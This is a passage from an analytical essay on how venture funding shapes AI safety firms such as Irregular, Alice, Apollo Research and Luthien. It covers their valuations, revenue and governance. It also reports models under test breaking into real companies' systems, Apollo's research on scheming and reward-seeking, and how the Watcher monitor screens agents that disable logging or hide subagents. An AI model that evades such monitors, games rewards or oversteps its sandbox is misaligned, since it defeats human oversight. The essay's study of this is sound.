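Either figure is the kind of result venture investors hope for. With its usual 12.5% stake, the reference fund would get back two and a half times its own size. The result is less clearly good for the 2026 investors. Four times their money in about nine months is a very high rate of return, but venture firms surveyed by Gompers and colleagues said they require 5.5 times on average. At a $1.25 billion entry price, that would take a sale of about $6.9 billion, even with no further dilution. An investor who still expected the company to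 become much larger might have preferred to wait, but this is an inference from the arithmetic, and there is no public evidence that any investor objected to a sale.

We don't know why no purchase followed, or which side lost interest, so we can't infer from the talks whether Goodfire would have accepted $5 billion. Because the buyer only considered that price, it is also weaker evidence of Goodfire's value than a completed sale would be.

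Even so, $5 billion seems too high a price to be based on Goodfire's sales. At ten times revenue, the company would need sales of $500 million a year, and nothing suggests that it is near that. OpenAI would have been paying for researchers and techniques that could help with an urgent problem of its own. A company with few potential customers could therefore still give a venture fund the exit it needs, if one of those customers wants to buy it. Founders who expect this have less reason to chase a mass market, though they still have to be useful to a few very rich companies. The drawback for safety is the exclusivity that McGrath described. A buyer could keep the best methods for itself, which would leave other developers' models no safer.

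OpenAI did reach a smaller agreement with Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as outside groups that will work within the company to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. They can publish their findings, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays. The arrangement includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest. Goodfire has some unusual conflicts, because it will be assessing a company that considered buying it and whose models it uses in its own product, and because one of its shareholders is Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival.

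## Irregular and other testing firms: services revenue at software prices

Goodfire did not expect frontier developers to buy many of its training methods, but those developers do pay outside firms to test their models. Irregular, an Israeli startup, has built its business on these contracts. In September 2025 it announced $80 million in venture funding, with a reported valuation of $450 million. Its yearly revenue was in the "millions". Testing takes a lot of skilled people's time, and consultancies usually sell for much less per dollar of revenue than software companies. Irregular's investors paid a high price even for a software company, though the business looked largely like a service.

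### What a developer pays for

An evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it could run a cyberattack without human help. In red teaming, testers act as malicious users and look for ways to make a model misbehave. Developers commission both before a release so they have time to add safeguards.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a typical evaluation. The testers choose a threat that matters to the developer, build a simulated environment such as a fictional company's network, and give the model a goal inside it. They run thousands of simulations or more with varied settings, on the new model and on at least one other for comparison. The usual turnaround is 48 to 72 hours. The developer may cite the results in its system card, the document it publishes about a new model's abilities and risks.

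Computers run the tests, so most of the human work comes before and after. Specialists in AI, cybersecurity and test design create each scenario, and someone has to read enough of the logs to know what the model did. The developer whose model is being tested pays for all this. Irregular also works for governments, including the UK's.

Each new generation of models needs new tests. In November 2025, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models within about two weeks. Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight* says the simple tasks the company had used a year earlier were "no longer sufficient". Its *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reports that recent models had solved most of them, even those rated hard. Irregular therefore built longer scenarios, which no model it had tried could complete at the time. Its *FrontierCyber* describes another set of tests, which brings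 real systems into a controlled environment and took about six months to build.

Suppose ten specialists, each costing $300,000 a year, spend six months building a set of tests. The set costs $1.5 million, which is $150,000 per developer if ten developers use it before it becomes obsolete, or $375,000 if only four do. This part of the business resembles software because the firm builds something once and sells it several times. The resemblance weakens as models improve faster, because the firm can then sell each set for a shorter time.

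### Irregular's plan to sell beyond frontier developers

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 as Pattern Labs. Nevo says they expected AI systems to become powerful and autonomous soon, and thought someone had to understand how those systems would behave. Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* reports that Sequoia Capital first invested $30 million. Within weeks, Sequoia, Redpoint Ventures and others invested about $50 million in a second round. The company then had 25 employees, and its founders said their revenue came from the largest developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

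CNBC reported the $450 million valuation, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026). If "millions" in yearly revenue meant less than $10 million, investors paid more than 45 times revenue. Early-stage firms in the survey by Gompers and colleagues required an average return of 7.5 times their money. An investor who bought at the $450 million valuation would need an exit of about $5.4 billion to earn that return, assuming the same dilution as in the reference fund. Sequoia may have invested its first $30 million at a lower valuation.

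Selling tests to a few developers could hardly support such an exit, and Irregular described a broader business from the day it announced the funding. Early in 2025, Irregular's post about its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet dealt mainly with evaluation, though it also mentioned creating "mitigations" with developers and governments. By September, Irregular said in *Introducing Frontier AI Security* that it was "building the defensive systems that will secure the next generation of AI", and it promised tools for wherever people create or deploy AI.

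Lahav explained the plan later that year in Sequoia Capital's *Securing the AI Frontier*, a podcast interview. When a Sequoia investor asked why Irregular wasn't selling directly to ordinary businesses, Lahav said it had chosen a "temporal niche". Frontier developers meet each new security problem first, so a firm that works closely with them can see what other companies will face six to 24 months later and have products ready. Under this plan, testing earns some revenue now and serves as research for a much larger market.

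Sequoia Capital made the same case in *Partnering with Irregular*, where it saw "much room to grow" because most businesses had barely begun to adopt AI. The early mention of mitigations suggests that the founders already wanted to do more than test, which would make this a case of selection. But Lahav gave the fullest account of the plan after the funding, to the company's own investor, so we can't rule out that Sequoia helped shape it.

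By 2026, Irregular had moved further into defense, with no obvious change in its customers. It described its business as "evaluations, simulations, and defenses" and listed Meta and American and European government agencies among its clients. In September, Nevo told Globes that the company was now helping to train models to be safer. The Globes article, *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026), also puts Irregular's staff at 50. Neither the company's description nor the article mentions a product for ordinary businesses, so the shift Lahav described had mostly not happened yet.

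### One error at four customers

In May 2026, models that Irregular was testing broke into real companies' systems. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name for one scenario without noticing that it matched a real domain, and they had left the simulation connected to the internet. A few models treated the real site as part of the exercise. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run.

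In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) reported that Irregular had confirmed that the breaches at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all came from this issue. Constantin saw the breaches more as a failure of supplier management than as evidence about four separate models. They were also a commercial danger for Irregular, because one error had affected four of its main customers, and losing them all could have eliminated most of its revenue.

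Irregular's clients apparently stayed. OpenAI and Anthropic said in August that they were still working with the company, and Nevo said in September that no client had left and that several relationships had deepened. Nevo has an interest in saying so, but it would make sense, because a developer that needs results within three days of finishing a model can't easily train a replacement supplier.

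The episode also bears on Irregular's independence, because its clients largely controlled when the public learned of a safety failure that involved them all. Martin (2026) reported on August 7, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that the company would not say whether other clients were affected. Irregular had told the relevant developers in late July, but Google didn't disclose its case until September. Irregular later wrote that it had timed its own account to follow its customers' statements "out of respect for their respective processes". Confidentiality is normal in security work, and Irregular says the owners of the affected systems were told.

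The repairs probably raised Irregular's costs. OpenAI wrote that the firm had paused the evaluations while it made changes. Irregular has since promised far more manual review of what models do during tests, and an internal team to challenge its assumptions. Ordinary monitoring software is little help because the models are supposed to behave like attackers, which constantly sets off alarms.

### Alice, Gray Swan and Haize Labs

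Alice, a much larger testing firm, began in 2018 as ActiveFence, which helped social networks find fraud, extremist propaganda and other harmful content. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the company's managers realized they could also use their records of how people abuse online platforms to test AI models. Globes' *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m* reports that the company renamed itself in January 2026 and has about 400 employees.

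Apax Digital led Alice's $140 million round in August 2026. Alice (2026) reported that it worked with eight of the ten leading AI developers, and that its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its continuing contracts) was close to $100 million. Its AI business had grown more than 500% in two years. Alice's researchers test developers' models before release. The company also sells ordinary businesses software that simulates attacks on their AI systems and monitors the systems' inputs and outputs.

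Alice did not announce a valuation, and reports of it differ. *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* (Dina, 2026) lists three: close to $1 billion according to Alice's chief executive, $800 million in Globes, and $700 million to $800 million in Calcalist. With revenue near $100 million, those valuations are seven to ten times revenue. At $800 million, the reference fund's 12.5% stake would be worth $100 million, less than half the size of the fund.

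Investors were therefore willing to pay close to a software price for a company with a large testing business. But the multiple covers everything Alice sells, including its older work for online platforms. Alice doesn't break down its revenue, so we can't tell what investors would pay for the testing alone.

Gray Swan, which grew out of academic research on how AI systems fail under attack, also serves both groups. Pulse 2.0's *Gray Swan Raises $40 Million Series A To Scale AI Security Platform* reports that it raised $40 million in 2026 and has more than 20 customers, including frontier developers and large businesses. Snowflake, a data company, builds Gray Swan's protective software, Cygnal, into its AI products. Madrona, which co-led the round, reports in *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* that Gray Swan's recurring revenue grew more than tenfold over two quarters. But the company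 could still be small if that growth started from a small base, and 20 customers paying $2 million each would bring in only $40 million a year.

Haize Labs seems to have changed its product the most. Signalbase's *Haize Labs Closes $12.5M Seed Round for AI Trust & Safety* described Haize as mainly stress-testing and red-teaming other people's AI. A more recent profile on a conference website, AI Engineer's *Haize Labs*, describes a company that builds AI agents for businesses and uses testing to make them reliable. If that is accurate, Haize has moved from checking AI products to selling them. Both descriptions are brief and come from outside the company, and neither shows whether investors influenced the change.

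### What a dollar of testing revenue is worth

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering a product or service. None of these four companies has published its gross margin, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose a software company keeps 80 cents of each dollar of revenue, while a testing service keeps 40 and pays the other 60 to its testers. If buyers paid 12.5 times gross profit for either business, the software company would sell for ten times revenue and the testing service for five times.

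In practice the service would probably sell for a multiple below five, because it has to hire more people to grow and win each project separately, while a software customer often renews by default. A multiple of two is plausible for a slow-growing service. The table shows what each multiple requires for the reference fund's $2 billion exit.

| Revenue multiple | Yearly revenue needed | Payment from each of ten customers | Customers needed at $2m each |
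|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1bn | $100m | 500 |
| 5 | $400m | $40m | 200 |
| 10 | $200m | $20m | 100 |

There are perhaps ten developers whose models need this kind of testing. If each paid $2 million a year, the firm would have $20 million in annual revenue. It would be worth $40 million at two times revenue and $200 million at ten times.

Testing firms can raise their prices only so far. For $20 million a year, a developer could employ 50 specialists at $400,000 each, as many people as Irregular has. The developer would have to find those specialists and would lose the credibility of an outside test, so it might pay a testing firm some premium. But few developers would pay $100 million for a service they could reproduce for a fifth of that.

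### Automating the tests

AI agents could do much of the work that testers do now. A firm that spends $1.2 million on staff for a $2 million contract has a gross margin of 40%. If agents replaced three quarters of that labor and added $200,000 of computing, the firm's costs would fall to $500,000 and its margin would rise to 75%.

The firm might not keep the gain, because the developers make the best agents and can automate their own tests too. If competition pushed the price down to $1.3 million, the firm would earn the same $800,000 of gross profit as before. Automation alone also adds no customers, so ten contracts at $2 million would still bring in $20 million, which is worth only $200 million even at a software multiple.

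The startup RunSybil automates its testing and serves a bigger market. Its AI agent looks for security weaknesses in live software without human testers. Goldman (2026), in *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*, reported that the company had raised $40 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures. It sells continuous testing to companies such as Notion and Cursor, which would otherwise hire people for an occasional check. Vinod Khosla said there was little competition so far but that established security companies might enter the market. RunSybil shows that investors will fund automated testing, but it tests companies' software, which is a different job from judging whether a frontier model is dangerous.

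That job still needs human checking, as the incidents at Irregular showed. If errors were spread evenly at 1 in 10,000 runs, a project of 5,000 runs would have a 39% chance of at least one error. Irregular says its rate was lower and has since fixed the fault, but a firm that runs thousands of simulations for every new model can't ignore rare failures. It will spend part of what it saves on testers on people who supervise the tests.

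Automation could also make a testing firm less independent. If its agents ran on a model from a developer it tested, that developer would be both its customer and its supplier. The agents and the tested model might also share blind spots.

### Selling to ordinary businesses

A product for businesses that use AI could attract thousands of customers. Forrester's *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026* reports that in a late 2025 survey, 50% of organizations were trying out AI agents and 24% used them regularly. A $2 billion exit at ten times revenue requires $200 million in annual revenue, or 2,000 customers paying $100,000 a year each. The gross margin would be high if the customers all used much the same software, but gross margin excludes the cost of the sales staff needed to find them.

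A broader customer base would make it easier to give a developer bad news. A developer paying $2 million accounts for 10% of revenue at a testing firm that brings in $20 million, but 1% at a platform that brings in $200 million. Losing that customer would badly hurt the testing firm but have little effect on the platform.

Businesses mostly want different tests from the ones developers buy. A bank wants to know whether its customer service agent will leak account details or break company policy. Irregular's tests for developers check whether a new model could carry out a cyberattack by itself. If all ten developers kept paying $2 million each, their tests would bring in a tenth of the platform's $200 million, and its managers would have good commercial reasons to put their best people on the work that brings in the rest.

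Investors in these companies argue that the two kinds of work support each other. An Apax Digital vice president said in Alice's announcement that real-world attacks supply new tests, which improve customers' guardrails, and that customers' experience feeds back into both. Madrona makes a similar argument about Gray Swan's red-teaming platform and its business product. If they are right, a company that neglected frontier testing would also weaken the product it relies on for revenue. The argument is most convincing while the newest attacks appear first at the developers. It would weaken if the company could learn enough from the business product's own customers.

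Competition is also stiffer in this market. SentinelOne, a listed security company that invested in Alice, sells to the same buyers, as Dina points out. Gray Swan's arrangement with Snowflake puts its product in front of many customers, but also lets Snowflake stand between Gray Swan and its users.

### Testing required by law

A law could require developers to have their models tested before release. Developers would then have to buy tests even when money was short, and some would buy more than they do now. But a law that covered only frontier models would leave the firm with about ten customers, and each would still have to pay $20 million a year to support a $2 billion valuation at ten times revenue.

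A law that also covered businesses using AI for risky purposes would create many more buyers. It would probably require something closer to a standard audit, which is cheaper to repeat and so could have a good margin. But a common standard would also make it easier for rival firms to offer the same test at a lower price.

Legal requirements alone would not make testers independent. A developer that still chose and paid its tester could look for a lenient one. A regulator could choose the tester or charge developers a levy to pay for the work. It could also give the job to a public body, in which case private firms might lose the market.

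Companies can't yet plan around compulsory testing with much confidence. The White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI in August 2026, but *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish it. A startup could tell investors that compulsory testing was coming, but it would struggle to show them what the rules would require.

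### A testing firm that stays small

A testing firm can be a good business even if it doesn't suit a venture fund. Suppose it has $20 million in annual revenue from ten developers, a 40% gross margin and $4 million of overheads, which leaves $4 million of profit. The reference fund's share of a sale at two times revenue would be only $5 million, but founders who owned the whole firm could divide $4 million a year before tax. Most founders of venture-backed companies receive nothing at exit, according to Azevedo and colleagues, so many would do better with the smaller firm.

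Such a business could also last. Developers come back with every new model. Old tests become less useful over time, which costs the firm money but also gives developers a reason to return. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, sells evaluations of AI models alongside other security work, so it has other income if demand for evaluations falls. A firm of this kind doesn't need to invent a mass-market product, and it can finance modest growth from profits or from loans repaid out of revenue.

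Even for a company that cares only about honest testing, venture money has one advantage: the company can report a finding that drives away a major customer and still stay in business. Irregular's $80 million would pay 50 people $400,000 a year each for four years without any income. The smaller firm would need 20 years of profits to save as much, and losing two or three developers as customers could immediately wipe out its profit.

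That reserve obliges Irregular to grow. If Irregular spent the money and became a consultancy with $20 million in revenue, a sale at two times revenue would raise $40 million. Its investors would recover at most half of what they put in, and its founders would get nothing if the investors hold the usual liquidation preference.

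## Apollo Research: a nonprofit evaluator takes venture money from safety-minded funds

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, or secretly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. It works for the largest developers, as Irregular does, but it began in May 2023 as a nonprofit project. It had legal status through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles money and paperwork for newer groups.

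At the launch, the founders were already considering forming a company. They wrote that the choice would depend on how much philanthropic money they could get and whether they found something to sell that also made AI safer. Their two candidates were auditing or red-teaming services and interpretability tools. But they would have preferred to rely entirely on philanthropic or public money, because they thought maximizing profit from such work would create perverse incentives. They estimated that they were $1.4 million short for the first year and could use another $7 million to $10 million.

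In January 2026, Apollo became a public benefit corporation and announced a venture funding round. Several of the investors were funds particularly interested in AI safety, which might put less pressure on a company to pursue large markets than a large general fund would.

### Why Apollo became a company

Apollo Research (2026) said demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It thought safety research was far behind where it needed to be, and that a company could more easily grow to the necessary size. It also expected AI safety to become a large market as AI spread through the economy, and intended to help create that market.

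50Y, an early-stage venture firm, led the seed round. Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the Safe AI Fund (SAIF) joined, along with other funds and several individuals. Apollo said investors had offered more than it wanted to raise, but did not disclose the amount or the valuation. At Walker's median seed valuation of $24.3 million, an exit of about $290 million would return 7.5 times the investors' money, assuming the reference fund's dilution. Strong demand may have pushed Apollo's valuation above the median.

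Apollo used the money to build a separate product team. Philanthropists still fund some of its governance work and research.

The founders had been thinking about a company for almost three years, so these investors did not give them the idea. But the product differs from the two candidates of 2023. It monitors coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. Such agents were rare in 2023, so the new plan may simply reflect how AI developed. The new product also has many more potential customers.

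### What the safeguards can block

Apollo reserved the third of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. If the board grows to six seats, the sixth will also go to a mission director.

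Assuming the board decides by simple majority, Kokotajlo needs one other director's vote to block anything. On a board of six, two mission directors and one ally could block a proposal by tying the vote, but they would need a second ally to pass one of their own. The mission directors' seats would help founders who wanted to resist their investors. They would constrain the company much less if founders and investors agreed on a profitable change, although a mission director would hear about it early and could resign in public. Apollo did not announce any veto over a sale of the company or explain who can remove a mission director.

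The other safeguards are weaker. PBC status lets directors turn down a profitable plan for the sake of the mission, but doesn't oblige them to. A separate product team can keep customers' requests from taking up researchers' time, though the same executives and board set both budgets. Philanthropic money lets research continue if the product doesn't sell, as long as donors will still support a group with shareholders.

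Apollo also had to move its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. An outside firm valued it, and the new company paid that price, so investors did not get charitable assets cheaply. The payment does not give the nonprofit a say in how the company uses the intellectual property. Apollo had not decided exactly what to do with the nonprofit, except that its remaining funds would go toward the same mission.

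Another protection predates the change by two months. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on a test's result. It also rules out taking grants or investments, on top of evaluation fees, from organizations Apollo evaluates. OpenAI therefore could not buy shares in Apollo, as Anthropic did in Goodfire, while Apollo tests its models. But Apollo generally asks developers to pay a market rate for evaluations, so a developer could still use its position as a customer to put pressure on Apollo.

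### Watcher and its market

Apollo introduced its product, Watcher, in February 2026 with the networking company Tailscale. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), a company running hundreds of coding agents doesn't have enough human attention to review everything they do, so it must either slow the agents down or accept the risk.

Watcher checks each action in three steps before the agent carries it out, according to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*. Fixed rules settle about 55% of actions, for example by approving anything that only reads a file. A cheap language model then checks the rest for possible danger and passes about 6% of all actions to a more capable model, which makes the final decision. Watcher blocks fewer than one action in a thousand.

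In Apollo's own tests, Watcher caught 93% of serious failures and blocked no harmless actions. Apollo made the test cases by inserting failures into records of real coding sessions, so these failures may be easier or harder to catch than those customers will encounter. Monitoring adds 3% to 5% to the cost of running the agent.

The natural buyer for the business version of Watcher is a company's security team, which can set different rules for different departments. Apollo publishes no price for it and asks interested companies to book a call. A basic version is free, and Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* advertises it to individual programmers as taking under a minute to install. It sends agents' actions to Apollo's servers for grading, so Apollo presumably pays for the grading models. If 10,000 free users each spent $200 a month on agents, monitoring them would cost Apollo between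 $720,000 and $1.2 million a year.

If employers paid a hypothetical $20 a month per programmer, Watcher would earn $24 million a year from 100,000 programmers, more than the $20 million earned by the firm in the earlier example, which tests models for ten developers. Watcher would need about 830,000 programmers for a $2 billion exit at ten times revenue. There are tens of millions of programmers in the world, so a shortage of possible customers is unlikely to limit Watcher.

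Anthropic and OpenAI have built monitors for their own coding agents, which compete with Apollo's product, Watcher. Apollo spent part of 2026 looking for weaknesses in both monitors, according to a list of its work beside Apollo Research's *Apollo's product vision* (2026). The two companies are also Apollo's suppliers, because Watcher uses their models by default. Unlike their monitors, Watcher works with agents from different developers. But Apollo admits that security teams find it hard to judge what Watcher is worth, because nobody knows what a prevented accident would have cost.

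Watcher has some connection to scheming, since it looks for agents that turn off logging or start other agents outside the monitor's view. It scores each action from 1 to 10 by how much control the user would lose, counting both damage to files or systems and signs that the agent has stopped following the user's wishes. Apollo says most failures today are ordinary damage, so a bank buying Watcher this year would mostly be paying to prevent leaks and deletions. Apollo expects loss of control over the agent itself to become the main problem as agents work for longer.

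### Hobbhahn's case for safety products

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, defended this kind of business in *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal essay released with the announcement. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can automate safety research, for example by running a project that would take a human expert six months. An AGI safety product makes such systems meaningfully safer and earns a profit.

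The argument depends on whether making today's AI safer for customers also helps with more dangerous systems later. Hobbhahn thinks it often will, because AGI will probably be a scaled-up version of current models, and many of today's tools will carry over. Some common business problems also resemble the ones that worry safety researchers. For instance, controls that limit what a malicious employee can access can also limit a misaligned AI. A company can improve its methods on common problems, where it gets plenty of data and quick feedback, and then apply them to rarer and more dangerous ones. Hobbhahn accepts that the argument should not convince anyone who thinks AGI safety mainly needs theoretical breakthroughs.

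Hobbhahn estimates the market by comparing it to computer security, which is about 5% to 10% of the size of the IT market. A similar share of AI spending would be huge, though Hobbhahn says the share could be much smaller if AI turns out to be easy to align. Ordinary companies might eventually serve this market without help from people worried about AGI, but Hobbhahn thinks they would arrive too late, because they would wait for customers to suffer losses and some of the risks are catastrophic the first time they happen.

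The essay also argues for venture money in particular. Hobbhahn expected that a safety group could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated research in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that venture investors would provide money faster than philanthropists. The median seed round is $4.1 million, so a company that followed this plan with investors' money would soon need much larger rounds.

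Hobbhahn openly acknowledges the danger of "getting pulled sideways". A company might start by selling safety tests to AI developers, then find that they pay more for capability tests or training environments. It might build safety monitors, then find that using them to analyze performance is a better business. Or it might decide that AI developers are too small a market and build products for other businesses, with no clear reason to think the work will help with AGI.

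Hobbhahn, who admits he is personally concerned about trading safety for profit, wrote that there is almost always "some argument for why this could actually be better in the long run". For example, selling capability tests might help the company grow and so increase its safety budget, and monitoring for ordinary mistakes might improve its safety monitors. Because such arguments are sometimes right, the bad ones are hard to recognize.

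Apollo's move from testing models to selling Watcher closely resembles the last of Hobbhahn's examples, except that Apollo has a reason to think the work will carry over to AGI. Hobbhahn wrote, however, that this had not yet been "verified in practice". Apollo could check this by running Watcher on the scheming its researchers produce in experiments and publishing how much it catches.

### Objections in the comments

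One reader of Hobbhahn's essay, who was also thinking of building safety monitors, worried that such monitors would mainly make AI more reliable for business. If companies limit their use of AI because it is unreliable, a good monitor will lead them to use it more, and AI developers will earn more. The reader suggested asking whether a developer that cared about safety only as far as it was profitable would build the same product. Watcher may not pass that test, since Anthropic and OpenAI built similar tools, although neither company is indifferent to safety.

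Someone on Apollo's side replied that faster coding outside the big developers would do little to advance the most capable models, which hundreds of people already work on full time. The reader answered that those people aren't all building monitors, and that more profitable AI would still make it easier to fund the next models. Any effect on developers' income must be tiny at Watcher's current size, but it would grow if Watcher became as successful as a venture fund needs it to be.

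Another commenter thought Hobbhahn was too careful. The commenter argued that many successful startups change their product at least once, so founders should first find something that sells, even if it does less for safety, and build a second product when they have more money and staff. This is sensible business advice, and a company with more money could do more safety work. But Hobbhahn had warned about this kind of reasoning. Nothing would force the company to go back to safety, and by then it would have hired staff and found investors for the first product.

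A third question was whether PBC status is worthwhile. The chief executive of an ordinary company can usually defend a costly decision as good for the business in the long run, and investors might prefer the ordinary form. Someone from Fulcrum Research, another safety startup, replied that no investor had minded its PBC status at the seed stage, and thought the same was true of Theorem Labs. This is encouraging, but it covers only two companies and their earliest investors.

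### Apollo's research since the change

Apollo changed its research priorities in 2026, putting the "science of scheming" first and evaluations second (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). Tests of current models can't show what the next generation will do, so Apollo wanted to study how trends in training, such as practice on longer tasks, affect models' behavior. Developers pay for evaluations, but basic research on scheming has no obvious buyer, so one wouldn't expect investors who wanted more revenue to push for this change.

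Apollo Research continued its evaluations, and its *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage. Apollo also worked on a paper, summarized in its *Reducing the risk*, that found that the reinforcement learning used on commercial models makes them more likely to do whatever they predict will score highly.

In September, Apollo began to argue publicly for testing in which outside evaluators have the same access as employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed out that outside testers usually saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Testing at that stage would not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

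OpenAI agreed to a limited version in the November program that also included Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who would work inside OpenAI for four months. They would investigate whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out this behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

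Mowshowitz (2026) describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

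Critics thought this was too little. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, added that none of the outside assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages.

Within three weeks, Apollo was also complaining. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the limits might leave Apollo unable to say whether the models can act against users.

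We can't yet tell whose account of the scope is right. But Apollo criticized a company that supplies one of Watcher's models and may be paying for the assessment. That is good evidence that Apollo's commercial interests had not silenced it.

There is less evidence about how Apollo divides its time and money. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists Hobbhahn under "Monitoring & Product" as well as leadership, so the chief executive works at least partly on Watcher. Apollo doesn't say how many of its staff work on the product. It has also been a company for only ten months. It has announced only a seed round, and investors would be more likely to apply pressure when it needed a second round or sales fell short.

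### Luthien and Seldon Lab

Luthien, a smaller safety group that builds tools for coding agents, made the same change soon after Apollo. One reason was that it had joined Seldon Lab, a startup accelerator that ran from January to April 2026 and accepted only for-profit companies. Luthien also said that grants moved too slowly for its market and that it was still waiting for the IRS to make donations to it tax-deductible.

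A funder's rule influenced Luthien's legal form, by the safety group's own account. The case is weaker evidence that the rule affected Luthien's product, because the founders already wanted to sell tools quickly and might have formed a company anyway. Hobbhahn had suggested that funders pay for six months of exploration and treat the money as an investment or a donation depending on whether the founders found a product. He named Seldon Lab as one of the programs closest to this idea, but Luthien had to choose a for-profit structure to take part.

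Luthien's safeguards rely more on its two founders, who have signed pledges to the mission and whose shares carry seven votes each. If every other share carries one vote, the founders will control a majority of votes as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. But this doesn't protect the mission if they change their minds. Luthien's charter allows for an independent mission director, similar to Apollo's, but the founders have postponed the appointment and set no deadline.

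### What a smaller fund needs

AI safety funds don't all have the same goals. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the accelerator Y Combinator, started SAIF to show that safety can be profitable. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he wrote that investors in safety startups "are chasing returns". Macroscopic Ventures and Halcyon make grants as well as investments, so they can also support work that will never earn a profit.

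In the same article, Ralston wrote that purely profit-driven solutions were unlikely to deal with some of the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems, and called for public investment and sustained research. Apollo was founded to reduce those threats, and SAIF is one of its shareholders. Ralston's argument supports Apollo's decision to keep raising philanthropic money for research.

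Specialist funds also tend to be small, so they need smaller exits. Suppose a $25 million fund pays $5 million in fees over ten years and invests the other $20 million. At the median seed valuation, an 8% stake costs about $1.9 million, so the fund can buy ten. Three later rounds, with the same dilution as in the reference fund's example, reduce each stake to 5%. One company must then be worth $500 million ($25 million ÷ 0.05) to return the whole fund, compared with $2 billion for the reference fund.

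A company valued at ten times revenue needs $50 million in yearly revenue to be worth $500 million. Ten frontier developers could provide that by paying $5 million each for testing, although anyone buying the company would probably pay a lower multiple for a service business. Watcher would need about 210,000 programmers paying $20 a month, a quarter of the number required for a $2 billion exit.

The small fund still depends on rare successes, because its ten companies need a combined exit value of $1.5 billion to triple the fund's money before the profit share.

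### When larger funds join

The small fund has spent all its money on seed stakes, so it can't invest in a company's next round. The company has to get that money from customers, philanthropists or a larger fund.

Suppose it chooses the reference fund, and a buyer later offers $500 million. The table assumes that the rest of each fund's portfolio has already returned 60% of the fund's size and that the profit share is again 20%.

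| | Small fund | Reference fund |
|---|---|---|
| Size of fund | $25m | $250m |
| Stake at sale | 5% | 12.5% |
| Proceeds from a $500m sale | $25m | $62.5m |
| Share of the fund returned | 100% | 25% |
| Partners' profit share after the sale | $3m | nothing |

The company could instead refuse the offer and take a 20% chance of becoming worth $3 billion and an 80% chance of becoming worthless. On average, that gamble pays both funds 20% more than the sale, because each owns a fixed percentage of the company. A small fund would therefore not automatically favor selling. But its partners would be giving up a certain $3 million for a 20% chance of $28 million, and many people would take the certain money. The reference fund's partners would give up nothing for a 20% chance of $55 million.

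The small fund may have little influence by then. An investor leading a later round commonly negotiates a board seat and a right to block a sale, while a seed investor with 5% often has neither. A small safety-minded fund therefore relieves the pressure mainly while the company can do without a large fund's money. Apollo might manage that with Watcher's sales and its donors' support, but a computing budget of $10 million to $100 million would make it much harder.

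Friendly early investors can have a more lasting effect through the terms they accept. Apollo had its first mission seat in place before any large general fund could object, so a new investor would have to ask for its removal. The investor might do that or ask for a seat of its own. If new investors took the fourth and fifth seats, Apollo would have one mission director on a board of five and would gain a second only if the board added a sixth seat.

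## Conjecture and Elicit: alignment research groups that built general products

Other safety groups went into business before Apollo. Conjecture, in London, started in 2022 as a for-profit lab for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. By the end of 2024 it was offering a platform on which any programmer could build AI applications. Elicit began at a nonprofit called Ought, became a company in 2023 and sells an AI research assistant to scientists. Both companies have argued that their general products help make AI safer.

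### Conjecture's plan to pay for research with products

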